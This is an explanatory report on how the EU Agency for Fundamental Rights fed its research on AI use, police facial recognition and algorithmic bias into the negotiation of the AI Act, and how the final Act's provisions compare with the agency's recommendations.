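# The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and the negotiation of the AI Act

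## The agency, its powers and its work on AI before April 2021

The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) is the EU's expert body on human rights. It is based in Vienna, and it collects data, runs surveys, studies the law and advises the EU institutions and member states. It cannot make law, rule on complaints or enforce anything. Between 2021 and 2024 the EU institutions negotiated the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which sets common rules for artificial intelligence across the Union. The agency had no vote in the negotiations, but it had research on how European organisations were using AI and several channels for presenting that research to the people writing the law.

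### Mandate

The EU set up the agency in 2007 as the successor to the European Monitoring Centre on Racism and Xenophobia, which had worked in Vienna since 1997. The agency's main reference text is the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which gathers civil, political, economic and social rights in one document and has had the same legal value as the EU treaties since December 2009. The Charter binds EU bodies in all their work, and member states when they apply EU law.

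Molnár (2026), in *The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights*, describes the agency as a mixture of advisory committee and research institute. Molnár, a legal researcher at the agency who wrote in a personal capacity, puts its staff at about 110 and its 2025 budget at roughly €26.6 million, making it one of the less well-resourced EU agencies in justice and home affairs.

Article 4 of the founding law, the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 168/2007* (2007), lists the agency's tasks. It may gather and compare data, carry out research, publish an annual report on fundamental rights and reports on particular themes, and address opinions on "specific thematic topics" to the institutions, on its own initiative or at their request. Under the article's second paragraph, however, its conclusions, opinions and reports may concern a Commission proposal, or a position an institution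 has taken during the legislative procedure, "only where a request by the respective institution has been made". According to the preamble, the agency is to advise without interfering in the procedures that the treaties lay down. It may therefore warn in general terms that police use of facial recognition threatens privacy, but it may not publish an opinion on whether a given article of a pending bill respects the Charter unless it is asked to.

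The agency's mandate changed while the AI Act was under negotiation. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/555* (2022), adopted on 5 April 2022, left the request rule in place, updating little more than its treaty references, but extended the agency's scope to police cooperation and judicial cooperation in criminal matters. Until then, Molnár writes, the agency had acted only timidly in those fields, mostly when the Parliament asked it to, because lawyers disagreed about whether its mandate covered them. Even so, it had published a paper on live facial recognition in law enforcement in 2019.

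### The making of the AI Act

Most EU laws begin with a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The European Parliament, whose members are directly elected, and the Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the national governments, each settle their own position on it. Negotiators from all three institutions then meet behind closed doors, in talks known as trilogues, to agree on a single text. Parliament and the Council must both adopt that text before it becomes law.

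The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and the Parliament adopted its own in June 2023. They reached a deal in trilogue in December 2023 and adopted the text in 2024. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

Before the AI Act was proposed on 21 April 2021, the agency was legally free to set out what a future AI law should contain, because there was no proposal for the request rule to apply to. After that, it could publish an opinion on the text itself only if asked.

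### Formal opinions and other forms of advice

No known record shows an institution requesting a formal opinion on the AI Act. Molnár lists the main subjects on which institutions have requested opinions: several migration and asylum files, notably between 2015 and 2019, the implementation of the Charter and, more recently, simplified standards for corporate sustainability reporting. The article also cites a 2019 opinion on a proposed regulation against terrorist content online, a recent precedent for a digital file, but does not list one on the AI Act. FRA's *European Parliament*, a web page on the agency's dealings with that institution, gives examples of opinions on cross-border criminal investigations and on the property of registered partners, but none on the AI Act. The FRA publications calendar for the weeks after the proposal, from 30 April to early July 2021, marks only one document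 as a formal opinion, and it concerns equality law.

Most likely, nobody asked FRA for an opinion on the AI Act, since it would be odd for all of these pages to omit an opinion on such a prominent law. The lists do not prove this, because they give examples, are not presented as complete, and sometimes disagree. Molnár states that the Council had never requested an opinion on a legislative proposal, whereas FRA's *Council of the European Union and Presidencies of the Council* mentions one from 2008, on a planned law about airline passenger records.

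The agency also had ways to make its views known without issuing a formal opinion. It publishes research reports and an annual Fundamental Rights Report, which it presents each year to the Parliament's Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs. Its staff speak at committee meetings and hearings and answer queries from members of the Parliament and their assistants. In the Council, FRA lists contributions by its director to meetings of ministers and regular expert input to the working parties in which national officials prepare the ministers' decisions, including those on fundamental rights and on law enforcement. The agency also contributes through speeches and conferences. The influence of this work is harder to trace than that of a formal opinion, which records the agency's assessment of a bill's provisions. A remark at a hearing may affect an amendment without anyone recording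 the link.

In 2018 the Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from universities, civil society and industry, one of whom represented the agency. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of 2019 recommended that developers assess the impact on fundamental rights before building a system that might harm them. The guidelines were voluntary, and the agency said in its annual report for 2019 that voluntary ethics could not replace legal duties.

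### The 2020 study

The agency's research on AI began with short papers. *#BigData: Discrimination in data-supported decision making*, from 2018, discussed how automated decisions can discriminate and what might be done about it. A 2019 paper covered data quality and how poor data introduce errors and bias into a system. The project's main publication came out in December 2020, while the Commission was drafting its proposal. Ecorys, the consultancy that carried out the fieldwork, places the assignment in the context of the agency's input into the EU's AI regulation in *The Safeguarding of Fundamental Rights during the increasing use of AI*.

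FRA's *Getting the future right* (2020) draws on interviews with 91 people in public administrations and private companies in Estonia, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Spain. The agency chose these countries because they differed in how far they had taken up AI and developed policies on it, and because they lie in different parts of the Union. Interviewers worked from set questions but could follow up on the answers. They asked what the AI system was for, what checks the organisation had made, what the interviewee knew about fundamental rights and what was planned next. They also held ten more interviews with outside experts from supervisory authorities and non-governmental organisations, and with lawyers. All but two of the companies used AI in their own operations and did not sell it. The study therefore mainly provides evidence about organisations that use AI, which the Act now calls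 deployers, although some had also built their systems.

The report concentrates on four areas.

- **Social benefits.** One national institution had automated most of its decisions on unemployment benefit in 2019, after a change in the law allowed it. The system drew on the population register and tax records, checked the conditions and calculated the payment; a member of staff took over when data were missing or contradictory, or when the decision called for discretion. Elsewhere a public body tried to automate simple housing benefit cases and gave up, because the legislation changed too often and no legal basis existed for using machine learning in such decisions.
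- **Predictive policing.** One system combined past burglaries with the distance between burgled houses and the homes of known criminals, and produced a map of risk for the next six months. Another scored the danger of repeated domestic violence on a three-point scale from two questionnaires that an officer filled in. The officer could raise the score but not lower it.
- **Health services.** The examples included software that reads brain scans of stroke patients, a tool that estimates the probability of breast cancer from a mammogram, and a sensor plaster that tracks a patient's pulse and breathing.
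- **Targeted advertising.** Companies used machine learning to decide which advertisement to show to whom, at a scale that ruled out human review of each choice.

About two thirds of the systems that interviewees described were in use. The rest were pilots or still in development, and two had been halted after tests. Most interviewees gave efficiency as the reason for using AI. In about half of the interviews, the system played some part in decisions, mostly by supporting a person who made the final one.

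Almost every organisation had tested its system before using it, but the tests were mainly technical. Staff checked whether the system was accurate, outperformed the old one and was worth the money. An interviewee at an Estonian company said the firm had not really examined the legal side: "we looked at whether the system is profitable". Someone working on traffic cameras reported checks only on accuracy and data protection.

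Data protection was the exception because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. Most interviewees said that their organisation had done one, but FRA found gaps. Some assessments of predictive policing covered the underlying computer architecture but not the AI tool, and one interviewee in financial services believed that the duty applied to the data but not to the machine learning model. Technical staff often did not know what the lawyers had assessed.

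The interviews contain much less about other rights. Many interviewees knew that AI can discriminate, but they tended to discuss it only when asked, and then to rule it out for their own system. None described a formal, in-depth test. Interviewees often wrongly believed that a system cannot discriminate if it never receives a person's sex, age or ethnic origin. Other data can indicate these characteristics, as a postcode may for ethnic origin. One municipal official wanted to check a model for fairness but could not, because data protection rules blocked access to the necessary data.

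From these findings the agency drew six recommendations, which it printed under the label "FRA opinions". The label invites confusion: these were thematic opinions, issued on the agency's own initiative, and not formal opinions on a legislative proposal. The one that matters most for what followed concerns impact assessments. FRA advised the EU legislator to consider making them mandatory, for the public and the private sector alike, before the use of any AI system, and to have them cover every right in the Charter. Organisations would repeat them during use where appropriate and publish the results as far as possible. An assessment would need, at the least:

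- the purpose, context and legal basis of the system;
- the harm it could do, including the effects of wrongly flagging a person and of wrongly passing one over;
- the technology and the data behind it;
- its accuracy, broken down by as many groups as possible, for instance women and men.

Two arguments supported assessing AI systems for their effects on fundamental rights. The GDPR's assessment applies only to high-risk processing of personal data, so it can miss harm that has little to do with such data. Whether a system violates a right also depends on where and how an organisation uses it, so the software's design alone cannot rule out violations in every use. The agency could also point to Canada as a working model, since it already required its federal administration to assess automated decision systems using a questionnaire of more than 50 questions and a published score.

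The agency's remaining recommendations were less demanding or less specific. They included better-funded oversight bodies, clearer guidance on data protection, and information for people who want to challenge a decision. On discrimination, the agency suggested only that member states consider "encouraging" organisations to assess it, and that public money support research. Its director, Michael O'Flaherty, was firmer about organisations' role. He said in the FRA press release that they need to examine how their technologies interfere with rights "both in the development and use of AI".

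The agency's 101 interviews cannot show how common any practice is, because it did not choose the interviewees at random and covered only five EU countries. The report does not claim to map AI use even in those five. For a figure on prevalence, it relied on a Commission survey in which 42% of EU companies said that they used AI-related technology. The interviewers recorded what people told them and did not inspect the systems, so the study does not establish that any particular system discriminated. Some interviewees did not know whether a colleague had assessed fundamental rights, and interviewees may have failed to mention checks that did take place. Anonymity helped them speak freely, but it also prevents outsiders from verifying what they said.

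Such interviews can show what the people who run these systems know and what they think to check. The likely bias on that point strengthens the agency's conclusion, because someone facing questions about fundamental rights has every reason to mention a rights assessment if there was one, and few did. The study makes a good case that a gap existed, but it did not test whether a mandatory assessment would close it. The uneven quality of the data protection assessments gives some reason to doubt that it would.

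### The Commission's proposal

The proposal of 21 April 2021 sorted AI systems by risk. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities, but focused mainly on high-risk systems. These included AI used in areas the proposal listed as sensitive, such as hiring, education, access to benefits, policing and migration, as well as AI in products that already needed safety checks. A third tier, which included chatbots and artificially generated images, was subject to disclosure requirements. Other systems faced largely no new obligations. Of the agency's four areas, social benefits and much police use were on the high-risk list, diagnostic software could qualify as a regulated medical product, and ordinary targeted advertising fell outside the high-risk category.

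Most of the duties for high-risk systems fell on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider had to manage risks, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and confirm before sale that the system met the requirements. The organisation using the system, which the proposal called the "user" and the final Act calls the deployer, had far fewer duties. It had to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and, where the GDPR already required a data protection impact assessment, use the provider's information to carry it out. A benefits office that bought a scoring system did not have to assess beforehand which claimants the system might harm, or which of their rights beyond data protection it might affect.

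## Talks with ministers in 2021 and the rules on police facial recognition

The Commission's proposal also banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions. FRA had studied this technology two years earlier, and its director and staff repeatedly discussed it with ministers and officials in the first months of the negotiations.

### The 2019 paper

FRA's *Facial recognition technology*, published in November 2019, examined systems that compare faces from video cameras with a watchlist. It drew on published tests, case law and eleven interviews held between March and May 2019 in countries including Germany, France and the United Kingdom, which was then a member state.

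The software first finds the faces in the footage, then measures the features of each one and turns the measurements into a template, a mathematical description of the face. It compares this template with one for every photograph on the watchlist and gives each pair a score for how likely the two images are to show the same person. Because the score is only a probability, the police must choose a threshold above which the system reports a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more wanted people. Errors are more likely with footage from street cameras than with photographs taken at a police station, because nobody controls the light, the distance or the angle of the face on the street.

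An example with invented numbers shows why a low error rate can mislead. Suppose 50,000 people enter a stadium and 10 of them are on the watchlist. The system wrongly flags 0.1% of people not on the list and misses 10% of those who are.

- False matches: 49,990 × 0.001 ≈ 50
- Correct matches: 10 × 0.9 = 9

The police receive about 59 alerts, and roughly 85% of them point to the wrong person. If they raise the threshold enough to cut the false match rate to 0.01%, the miss rate rises to 30%. They then receive about five false alerts and seven correct ones, but three wanted people get in instead of one.

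A police trial at a Berlin railway station in 2017 and 2018 tested three facial recognition programs on passers-by, with about 300 volunteers standing in for wanted people. When the police counted a match as soon as any one program reported it, they missed 8.8% of the volunteers and wrongly flagged 0.34% of other people, a rate the German authorities considered unacceptable for a busy station. When all three programs had to agree, the false match rate fell to 0.00018%, or about two people in ten days at a station with 100,000 passengers a day, but the miss rate rose to 31.9%. FRA treated the choice between such settings as a legal question as well as a technical one. How many innocent people the police may stop for the chance of finding one wanted person depends on how much it matters to find that person and how much harm the stops do.

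None of the trials that FRA described compared results by sex, age or ethnic origin, and some had too few dark-skinned volunteers to do so. In every trial or planned use, an officer was to check each match before anyone acted on it, which removes many false matches. However, FRA warned that if an officer approves every match, the process is in effect automatic.

FRA also argued that facial recognition would raise fundamental rights concerns even if the software made no errors. People cannot easily hide their faces in public and may not know that a camera is comparing them with a watchlist. Scanning faces, storing the footage and compiling the watchlist each interfere with private life and data protection. Someone who does not know about the processing cannot ask to see the data, correct it or go to court. People may also stay away from demonstrations if they expect the police to identify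 them there, which affects freedom of expression and assembly. Children need particular care, partly because their faces change. The agency found that a match was reliable only if the child was at least six when photographed and no more than five years had passed since then. It also acknowledged benefits, such as finding missing or abducted children.

The watchlists were another concern. South Wales Police used lists of 400 to 1,200 people at sports matches and concerts. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, one list covered people "of possible interest to police" who posed no immediate risk, and the police did not tell the independent evaluators how they had compiled the lists. FRA noted that without that information it is hard to judge whether the use was necessary.

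The paper ended with conditions for any use of the technology:

- a clear and detailed law must govern it;
- live use should remain exceptional and serve only to combat terrorism and other serious crime, or to find missing people and victims of crime;
- authorities must keep the risk of wrongly flagging people to a minimum and treat anyone they stop with dignity;
- they need to assess the impact on all affected rights, and companies should not withhold the necessary information as a trade secret;
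- independent supervisors must have enough powers, money and expertise.

The agency went further on demonstrations, writing that it was difficult to imagine when using facial recognition on participants would be necessary and proportionate.

### Three meetings in 2021

Slovenia took over the rotating presidency of the Council in July 2021 and made fundamental rights in the face of new technology a priority in its justice programme. On 16 July it hosted an informal meeting of justice ministers at Brdo pri Kranju. O'Flaherty, the agency's director, and Didier Reynders, the European Commissioner for Justice, took part. According to the Presidency's press release, which IEU Monitoring (2021) republished, the ministers and O'Flaherty discussed the proposed AI Act, concentrating on how it dealt with biometric data. The ministers considered remote biometric identification for criminal prosecution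 invasive and thought it encroached on fundamental rights, especially privacy. The release does not report what O'Flaherty himself argued.

Four days later the Slovenian justice ministry held an online conference on the regulation of AI. The agenda in GOV.SI's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists O'Flaherty on a 50-minute panel about what AI is and why regulation matters, with the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Miha Lobnik, Slovenia's equality advocate. The next session was for presenting the proposal and giving feedback on it, and O'Flaherty was not among its listed speakers. This arrangement is consistent with the agency's lack of power to publish an opinion on a pending bill unless asked, although the organisers may have had other reasons for it. The chairs of the Parliament's committees on legal affairs and on civil liberties helped to open the event, according to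 GOV.SI's *At the virtual conference held by the Ministry of Justice*.

No published text of O'Flaherty's remarks at either meeting has been found. Bryson's slides come directly after the agenda in the ministry's collection of conference slides.

On 27 October, FRA spoke at the annual conference of eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs the Union's large databases for borders, migration and security. The Slovenian Presidency co-hosted the conference. FRA's *eu-LISA holds Annual Conference 2021* (2021) describes a talk on the opportunities and risks of AI in law enforcement, with live facial recognition as the example. The risks it lists concern data protection, asylum, discrimination, assembly, expression, children and legal remedies. Apart from asylum, these are the main themes of the 2019 paper, so FRA was probably repeating its earlier analysis to a new audience. Facial recognition was close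 to eu-LISA's own work, since five of the six databases that FRA had reviewed in 2019 already processed facial images or were due to.

### A ban or safeguards

In 2021 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, went beyond safeguards and called for a general ban on the automated recognition of people in public spaces. Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing* reports that the board softened its position in its later guidelines for the police but still considered remote identification in public "highly undesirable". European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil society groups, campaigned for a ban on biometric mass surveillance. Existing law already restricted the processing of biometric data, by the police under a separate directive and by most others under the GDPR. EDRi's *Remote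 biometric identification* argues that legal prohibitions need reinforcing because the capacity to process such data has grown so quickly. Supporters of a ban also pointed out that once a city has installed the cameras and software for even a single use, only the rules prevent wider use.

Many governments thought the exceptions were too narrow for police work. Despite the justice ministers' unease in July 2021, the Council's position of December 2022 added threats to critical infrastructure to the exceptions and allowed searches for suspects in a wider range of offences. The Parliament instead voted in June 2023 for a complete ban on live identification in public places.

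Neither the 2019 paper nor the accounts of the three meetings show FRA asking for a ban or a moratorium. The paper mentions San Francisco's ban without recommending one for Europe. It comes closest to calling for a ban when it states that any use that destroys the essential core of a right is unlawful, but it does not identify any such use. The rule against unrequested opinions on pending bills cannot explain why the paper did not call for a ban, because no bill existed in 2019. The agency seems to have believed that some police use could be lawful under strict conditions, so it had little to offer the Parliament in support of a complete ban and more that could help negotiators write the conditions for exceptions.

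### Live identification under Article 5

The final Act kept the ban and its exceptions. Article 5(1)(h), which has applied since 2 February 2025, prohibits the use of real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- searching for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
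- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a person suspected of one of 16 listed types of offence, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, where national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The police can rely on these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law that allows live identification, and a state may allow it for fewer purposes or not at all. The police may then use a system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for. They must weigh the harm of not using it against the consequences for everyone whose rights it affects, and observe limits on time, place and the people covered.

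Article 5(2) requires the police to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in a non-public section of an EU database. Neither requirement was in the 2021 proposal. In urgent cases, the police may start using the system before registering it, but they still need the assessment.

Each use also needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency, the police may begin without it if they apply within 24 hours. If authorisation is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data and results. They must report every use to the data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, which oversees compliance with the Act. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

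The ban does not cover border control areas, although FRA's 2019 paper dealt with border management as well as policing. It also does not cover companies that use facial recognition for their own purposes, though they remain subject to the GDPR.

### Recorded footage under Article 26(10)

After the G20 summit in 2017, police in Hamburg gathered video from eight railway stations, buses and other sources, picked out people they suspected of crimes, and used facial recognition software to look for the same faces in the rest of the footage. The city's data protection commissioner found that they had no legal basis for this. The 2021 proposal would have done little to restrict such searches. Kilian Gross, the Commission official who presented the proposal at the July conference in Slovenia, stated on a slide that no rules were planned for the use of recorded footage beyond existing data protection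 law.

Article 26(10) of the final Act sets looser rules for searches of recordings. When the police search recordings for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. The administrative authority need not be independent, as long as a court can review its decision. The crime need not be on the list of 16 or carry a four-year sentence. The police need no authorisation to make an initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. Detectives can therefore run a clear picture of a shop robber through a database without asking a judge. Such searches are probably among the most common uses of the technology.

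The article forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat of crime or a specific missing person. It also requires the police to document each use in the case file and report on their use every year. These duties do not yet apply, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

### The rules beside the 2019 conditions

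The Act meets most of the conditions that FRA set in 2019 for live identification. It limits use to much the same purposes, and it requires a specific national law, an impact assessment and the involvement of supervisors. It also requires a court or independent authority to approve each use, which FRA had not called for. Two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although member states may waive this by law for the police if they consider it disproportionate.

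The similarity is weak evidence of influence, because FRA had taken the restriction to terrorism and serious crime from the rules on police access to EU databases, where it was already well established. The Commission knew those rules at least as well as FRA did.

The Act is less strict on demonstrations than FRA wanted. It has no special rule for them, so a court could authorise live identification at a protest if one of the three purposes applied. The difference is greater for recorded footage. In 2019 FRA wanted a stricter test whenever police compare a face with a whole database, whether or not the image is live. Article 26(10) allows police to search a recording of a march the next day for a suspect in a much less serious offence than would have justified scanning it live.

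### The project on police use

FRA began a larger study of the subject in January 2023, during the negotiations. According to FRA's *Remote biometric identification for law enforcement purposes*, the study is meant to provide a "balanced assessment" of selected police uses, the safeguards they would need and practical guidance for officers. The agency put the fieldwork out to tender that year. Biometric Update's *EU wants data* gives a budget of up to €350,000 and a duration of 11.5 months, for research on six uses that police had introduced or were testing in at least four member states. In October 2023 FRA presented the project to some 200 people from governments, industry, universities and civil society at the Biometrics Institute's congress in London.

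The bids were due on 29 September 2023, and the negotiators reached a deal that December, so the fieldwork could hardly have informed the text. FRA first scheduled the report for the second quarter of 2026, then moved it to the third in a later version of its calendar (FRA, 2026). The report was out by mid-October 2026, when Interempresas' *La Agencia Europea de los Derechos Fundamentales reclama más controles* described its findings on facial and voice recognition in seven countries. The agency warned that controls were needed before the police started using such systems.

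Some police forces had already started using live facial recognition. In *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*, McConvey (2026) reported on 1 October that Italy had begun doing so. The study can still inform the national laws that Article 5 requires, including in countries that have not yet decided whether to allow live identification.

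## The 2022 bias experiments and the duty to test for bias

FRA also presented its views to the Parliament while the AI Act was under negotiation. On 30 November 2021 the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age held a public hearing on AI and bias. The committee drew up recommendations on AI policy but did not amend the bill. According to FRA's advance notice, *European Parliament hearing on AI bias*, its director, O'Flaherty, was to discuss how bias affects the development of trustworthy AI. No record of his remarks has come to light. At the time, FRA's own evidence on bias came mainly from short papers and the 2020 interviews.

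FRA's *Bias in Algorithms* appeared on 8 December 2022, two days after the Council adopted its position on the AI Act and six months before the Parliament adopted its own. It describes two experiments carried out for the agency by a consortium of data scientists and lawyers led by Rania Wazir, one on predictive policing and one on software that detects offensive speech. To explain why such tests matter, the report cites a scandal in which algorithms at the Dutch tax authorities wrongly labelled about 26,000 parents as having made fraudulent claims for childcare benefit. Many had an immigrant background, and the Dutch data protection authority found the processing discriminatory.

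### Feedback loops in predictive policing

Predictive policing software uses recorded crime to suggest where the police should patrol. Officers then detect more crime in the places they patrol, and those detections become new data for updating the software, which creates a feedback loop.

In an example invented for this report, two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 55 offences in the first and 45 in the second. The police then detect 100 more offences, and where they find them depends on where they patrol.

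- If all patrols go to the first district, its share of recorded crime rises to (55 + 100) / 200 = 77.5%.
- If patrols follow the records, 55 to 45, its share stays at (55 + 55) / 200 = 55%.

Sending all patrols to the apparent hotspot turns a small error in the records into a large one, while splitting them in proportion preserves the error. Reports from the public help because they do not depend on where officers are. If residents of each district also report 50 offences, the first district's share under concentrated patrols is 205 / 300, or about 68%.

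FRA's simulation used a fictitious city with about 200 crimes a month. Some of its settings came from crime statistics and victim surveys in cities such as Berlin and Barcelona. Because the researchers set the true crime rate, which nobody knows in a real city, they could compare it with where the patrols ended up. They also varied how often residents reported crimes and how easily officers noticed them.

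The simplest version had two districts with the same true crime rate, but started with 20% of patrols in one and 80% in the other. Each week the program updated its predictions and allocated patrols in proportion to them. A plain rule that followed past records kept the 20/80 split throughout. Naive Bayes, a basic machine learning method, sent every patrol to the second district after about 40 weeks.

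Naive Bayes did the same when the patrols started evenly divided. It sent all of them to the first district in five of ten runs and to the second in the other five. This took 75 weeks in some runs and more than 400 in one. Since the districts did not differ, the method must have amplified chance variations in the data.

A loop can form without machine learning, although the report states at one point that it cannot. The report's technical annex contradicts that statement, as do its other results, in which the plain rule also produced a runaway loop when one district had more crime and residents reported little or none of it. Machine learning is better described as speeding the process up.

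Patrols could also end up in the wrong place for reasons unrelated to the software. When residents of one district reported crime at more than twice the rate of residents in the other, and true crime was nearly equal, the district with slightly less crime could receive most of the patrols. The same happened when crime in one district was easier to see, as drug dealing is easier for officers on the street to notice than tax fraud.

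A more complex version covered 25 areas and used a model adapted from earthquake research, which assumes that one crime makes others nearby more likely, as a tremor brings aftershocks. The police sent five times as many officers to the predicted hotspots as elsewhere. Five areas began with higher recorded crime, although the true rate was the same everywhere. After a simulated year, the model's estimates had risen for those five and fallen for the others. Even when the researchers gave the model accurate historical records, it overestimated crime in the hotspots within a year. They saw the same pattern with car theft figures from Berlin's 138 subdistricts. Correcting old police records would therefore not be enough to prevent a feedback loop.

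Three measures can slow it. More reporting by victims and witnesses adds data that patrols have not influenced. Regularisation, a mathematical restriction on extreme predictions, stops the model from reacting too strongly to small differences. Downsampling leaves some detected crimes out of the training data to offset the extra detections that patrols produce. FRA recommended combining the three. It reported some success with simple technical methods such as regularisation, but gave no figures for how much they reduced the error.

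The simulation shows that a loop can form under the stated assumptions, but is not evidence that one has formed in any European police force. No officer in the simulation questioned the predictions, whereas in practice people decide where to send patrols. The program also assumed that a patrol makes detection five times as likely, a figure the researchers chose to keep the model simple.

The type of crime also affects how strong a feedback loop is. Precobs, a program used in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, predicts burglaries, which victims usually report themselves. A loop is probably weaker in Precobs than in software that relies on drug offences, most of which the police discover.

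The simulated residents also had no ethnic origin, so the experiment shows patrols going to the wrong districts but does not by itself show discrimination. If an over-policed district is home mainly to an ethnic minority, the address acts as a proxy for ethnicity, and the result may be indirect discrimination. This is unlawful unless the police can justify it as a proportionate way of pursuing a legitimate aim.

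The mechanism also operates outside policing. A bank sees repayment records only for the applicants it lends to, so it never finds out whether its credit model was wrong about those it turned down.

### Tests of offensive speech detection

For the other experiment, the researchers built nine detection models, three each for English, German and Italian. They trained the models on social media posts that people had labelled as offensive or not.

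- **Model 1** considers only which words occur in a post and ignores their order.
- **Model 2** adds word embeddings, which represent words as numbers so that words with similar meanings have similar values. Other developers had derived these from large collections of text.
- **Model 3** adapts an existing language model, which also takes the surrounding words into account.

The researchers then wrote test sentences from templates such as "I am [...]", "I love all [...]" and "I hate all [...]", and filled the gap with terms for different groups. This produced more than 7,300 sentences in English and about twice as many in each of the other languages, where nouns have masculine and feminine forms. About half were offensive. Because only the group term changed within a template, any difference in the score had to come from that term.

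The English models wrongly flagged 60% of inoffensive sentences containing terms for Muslims, 51% of those with "gay" and 38% of those with "Jew". For most other groups, they flagged very few inoffensive sentences but missed about half of the offensive ones. The German models wrongly flagged sentences with "refugee" most often. The Italian models wrongly flagged between 66% and 85% of inoffensive sentences about Muslims, Africans, Jews, foreigners, Roma and Nigerians.

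The scores for the statement "I am [...]" show the effect in an inoffensive sentence. Each score is the probability of offensiveness, averaged over the three models. German and Italian scores are for the feminine form, then the masculine.

| Term | English | German | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist | 11% | 18% / 18% | 30% / 30% |
| Christian | 5% | 18% / 21% | 43% / 34% |
| Jewish | 33% | 19% / 18% | 47% / 67% |
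| Muslim | 72% | 21% / 23% | 90% / 78% |

Results differed widely between models, which the averages do not show. "I am Jewish" scored 5% with the English Model 2 and 86% with Model 3. The effect of gender also depended on the model. In both German and Italian, Model 2 wrongly flagged masculine terms more often and Model 3 feminine ones, while Model 1 treated them almost alike. All three models in each language were trained on the same posts, so much of this bias must have come from the ready-made embeddings and language models.

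Adding a single word could also keep an offensive message from being flagged. One model gave "Kill all Europeans" a 73% probability of being offensive. Adding "Love" at the end lowered this to 45%, below the software's 50% threshold for flagging. The effect varied by group. In Italian, "Love all Jews" scored 73% with Model 1, and adding a second "love" lowered this only to 69%.

The invented sentences are good evidence that these nine models were biased, but they do not reliably indicate how often a platform makes such mistakes. People rarely post bare statements like the templates, and every model did worse on the templates than on real posts it had not seen before. On a measure that combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, the English models scored 0.91 to 0.92 on real posts and 0.69 to 0.76 on the templates. The results of the German Model 2 also changed considerably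 when the researchers retrained it.

In a further test on real posts, the English models wrongly flagged 5% to 6% of the inoffensive posts most likely to be in African American English, compared with 3% to 4% of those least likely to be. This gap is much smaller than those in the template tests, but software identifies dialects unreliably in short texts.

The researchers could not examine the platforms' proprietary software, and the models they used are far weaker than the language models of 2026. The scores are therefore out of date as a guide to current products, but the method still applies because anyone with access to a system can change one word and compare the results.

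### Requests for mandatory assessment

FRA's *Test algorithms for bias to avoid discrimination*, the press release for the report, quotes O'Flaherty as calling for "a system for assessing and mitigating bias before and while using algorithms". The report itself has six sets of recommendations, again under the label "FRA opinions". Three bear directly on the AI Act:

- the law should require both providers and users to assess high-risk systems regularly, before and after deployment;
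- it should give a clear basis for using sensitive data to detect bias, with safeguards;
- organisations that deploy speech detection should have to assess it for discrimination and share the necessary information with supervisors and, as far as possible, the public.

The others concern stronger equality law, research on languages other than English, and money and data for independent testing, which FRA hoped would also make impact assessments easier.

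These recommendations addressed the pending bill more directly than the agency's earlier work had, despite the rule against unrequested opinions. The agency declined to analyse the proposal's rule on feedback loops further because negotiations were continuing, but it cited and endorsed Article 10(5), on sensitive data.

Much of what FRA wanted from providers was already in the 2021 proposal. Article 9 required them to manage risks throughout a system's life, and Article 10(2) required them to examine their data for possible biases. The final Article 10(2), reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is more specific. Providers must look for biases likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". They must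 also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they find. The negotiators added the reference to feedback and the duty to act.

Article 15(3) of the proposal already required providers to address feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale, 20 months before FRA's report came out. FRA's simulation gave lawmakers an explanation of why the rule was needed. The rule is now Article 15(4), which also requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk of such loops as far as possible.

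The final text falls short of the agency's request in two ways. First, Article 10 is about data sets, while the speech experiment found bias in ready-made components that a provider may buy or download. A provider could examine its own training posts carefully and still miss that bias unless it also compared the finished system's results for different groups. Second, Articles 9 and 15 require testing but do not expressly require that comparison.

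The other gap is that the Act does not require all deployers to test high-risk systems for bias, although they must monitor how the systems work. Articles 9, 10 and 15 bind the provider, whereas FRA wanted deployers to assess their systems as well. In policing, the force that deploys the software creates the feedback loop by deciding where to patrol, and the company that supplied the software may not know what the force decided. The Act relies on the provider to collect such information through monitoring after sale.

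### Systems outside the high-risk list

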